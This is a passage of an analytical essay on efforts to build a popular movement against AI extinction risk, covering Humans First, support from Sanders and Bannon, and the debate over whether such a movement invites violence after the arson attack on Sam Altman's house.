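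Supporters also cannot tell whether they are reducing the risk of extinction, whereas a road safety campaign can count deaths to justify moving from seat belts to speed limits. Leicht therefore expects a movement to drift towards its supporters' other grievances, such as jobs, inequality or dislike of technology companies, until politicians can satisfy it with laws that do nothing about loss of control.

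His comparison is Britain's campaign to leave the European Union, which united people with many different motives behind one demand. He thought AI safety had no comparable demand. The call to prohibit superintelligence, published a month later, is arguably one, and it doesn't go out of date when training methods change. But as with the British campaign, its supporters would still have to agree on what the demand meant after they had won.

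Leicht also fears that organising would make existing support look fake. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposal that would have stopped states from passing their own AI laws. He credits public opposition, which Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn had channelled, and says it worked because senators believed it was genuine. A politician who hears from 5,000 angry people takes them as a sign that many other voters feel the same, which matters more to her than their 5,000 votes. If somebody recruited them, they are no longer a sign of wider anger.

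Finally, Leicht argues that people who know little about AI safety will judge all of it by the most extreme protesters they see on the news. Research on other causes suggests that radicals can help moderates, he says, but only when the public can tell them apart, which would be difficult if the same donors paid for both. He would rather support narrow groups with their own members, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against AI-generated images of child abuse. In a reply to a reader under *Interesting post but I think it can be easily misunderstood ;-)*, he said he has nothing against people organising themselves but opposes funders doing it for them as a strategy.

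His best example also supports his opponents' case. The senators changed course because of an angry popular campaign led by people with no background in AI safety, which is roughly what McCoy wants more of. The two men disagree about whether anyone can create such a campaign on purpose without spoiling it.

### Humans First

Humans First soon tested this. Two men from the Center for AI Safety incorporated the group in January 2026, and the center lent it money. It was officially non-partisan, with a left-wing coalition under McCoy and a right-wing one under Amy Kremer. Kremer was a founder of the conservative Tea Party movement and had helped organise the rally on 6 January 2021 before the attack on the Capitol. In March, dozens of people with opposed politics met in a New York church hall, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*. A month later, the group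 announced that it was now an organisation of grassroots conservatives, with Kremer in charge.

Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* gives two reasons for the change. Kremer said liberals and conservatives each need leaders they trust, and neither side would trust a group tied to the other. Supporters of the AI industry had also been calling the group a front for effective altruists. That charge has some basis, since by early 2024 the center had received more than $10.5 million from a foundation rooted in effective altruism, which is also Transformer's main funder. Kremer says she had not heard of effective altruism until a few months earlier and is not for sale.

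The attacks continued after the name change. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, wrote that the "populist packaging is familiar" but the contents were "something else entirely". Spitfire News objected instead to an organiser's praise for Senator Blackburn's AI plan, reporting that Blackburn had strongly hinted that her online safety bill was really about limiting what children could read about LGBTQ people. McCoy and Joe Allen, a conservative writer who had helped start Humans First, have both left.

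Leicht had predicted most of this. Opponents called the movement fake, its two halves separated, and its main activity shifted to data centres. But Kremer still makes the broader case for AI safety to members of Congress.

The group's protest against a data centre in Kenilworth, New Jersey, in July supports McCoy's side. More than 30 people, including Democrats, Republicans and people fed up with both parties, stood in heavy rain and wildfire smoke. Apart from one local organiser, Renee Spaziani, those whom Transformer interviewed knew little about Humans First beyond its name. Some progressives had emailed Spaziani to say they were worried about the group's politics, but she wanted to talk about the data centre. So the cross-party alliance that had failed nationally worked well enough at this local protest. But Transformer doesn't report that anyone there mentioned superintelligence, and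 moving a data centre to another town would do nothing to prevent it.

### Sanders and Bannon

Politicians and broadcasters can bring the subject to people who would never attend a protest. According to the Bores volunteer, Senator Bernie Sanders, who has spent his career attacking billionaires, now tells interviewers that there may be a 10 or 20 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction. In February 2026 he went to MIRI's offices in Berkeley to meet Yudkowsky and Soares. His supporters hear about the risk of extinction from someone they already trust on the power of large companies.

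Bannon reaches the opposite audience through his programme, *War Room*, where Allen was the editor for AI. Allen's main worry is transhumanism, the belief that technology can take people beyond human limits, which he thinks should trouble Christians in particular. He has never been convinced that AI will destroy humanity, though he thought the specialists' warnings were strong enough to start a movement. Listeners may therefore have become hostile to AI companies without hearing the case that a superintelligence could escape control.

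Bannon, Sanders, Glenn Beck and the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader all backed the Future of Life Institute's declaration on keeping humans in charge, along with trade unions and a conservative think tank. A spokesman for the institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that no other issue has put the four on the same side. The newspaper adds that these allies don't necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears.

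Support from both Sanders and Bannon gives some protection against the subject becoming partisan. One of Transformer's readers worried that it would, and argued that a purely left-wing movement would not sway a Republican administration. By September 2026 Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to say that AI was developing too fast, so the protection was limited. Nobody seems to have polled Sanders's or Bannon's followers before and after the two men took up the subject.

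### The attack on Altman's house

Early on 10 April 2026, three weeks after the first Stop the AI Race march, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a manifesto listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives. The man had reportedly posted 34 messages over a couple of years in PauseAI's public chat forum. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Within two days, police arrested two other people over shots fired at the same house. They reportedly had no connection to the first man arrested, and police released them while the investigation continued.

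People who work on AI safety quickly condemned the attack, but many other people online were delighted. Some Instagram users, posting under their full names, asked where they could contribute to bail. Transformer compares this to the enthusiasm for Luigi Mangione, the man charged with killing a health insurance executive in 2024. Those who cheered apparently did so because the target was a billionaire, not because they had been reading about superintelligence.

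Someone who accepts the argument about extinction may conclude that burning down one house is justified if it saves everyone. The campaign McCoy and Sherman propose carries a separate danger, because it is built on anger at billionaires and will attract some people who already like the idea of hurting them.

Transformer argues that angry people have less reason to act alone if they can join a march, lobby a senator or help a candidate, and that if safety advocates keep quiet, others will appeal to that anger less carefully. The opposing view is that to hold people's attention, a movement has to keep telling them how terrible the danger is, and that a larger audience is more likely to include someone unstable.

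The arrested man's history fits both views. If the reports are right, he had found a peaceful organisation, and taking part in its forum didn't stop him. But he posted only 34 messages in two years, and he may never have attended anything or had a friend in the group who might have noticed a change. One case can't settle the question. Researchers would need to compare how often group members and non-members who believe that AI threatens everyone turn to violence. Such violence is so rare that the comparison may never be possible.

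Communicators can still control what they say. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him saying on a podcast that the right response to the AI race was to go to the companies' laboratories and "burn them down". The center said the connotations of such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public, once it learned of the risk, would reasonably want to shut the companies down. His explanation may well be sincere, but someone who heard only the clip would not have known that he meant this.

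At the July march, three months after the attack on Altman's home, Trazzi led the crowd in chanting expletives about Altman and Amodei, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report cited by Financial Express. The chants were far from violence, but they fit poorly with his own explanation that the companies "can't stop the race, unless other people stop". If he is right, driving out any one executive would change very little. A speaker who says so gives a frightened listener a practical reason, as well as a moral one, to leave that executive alone.
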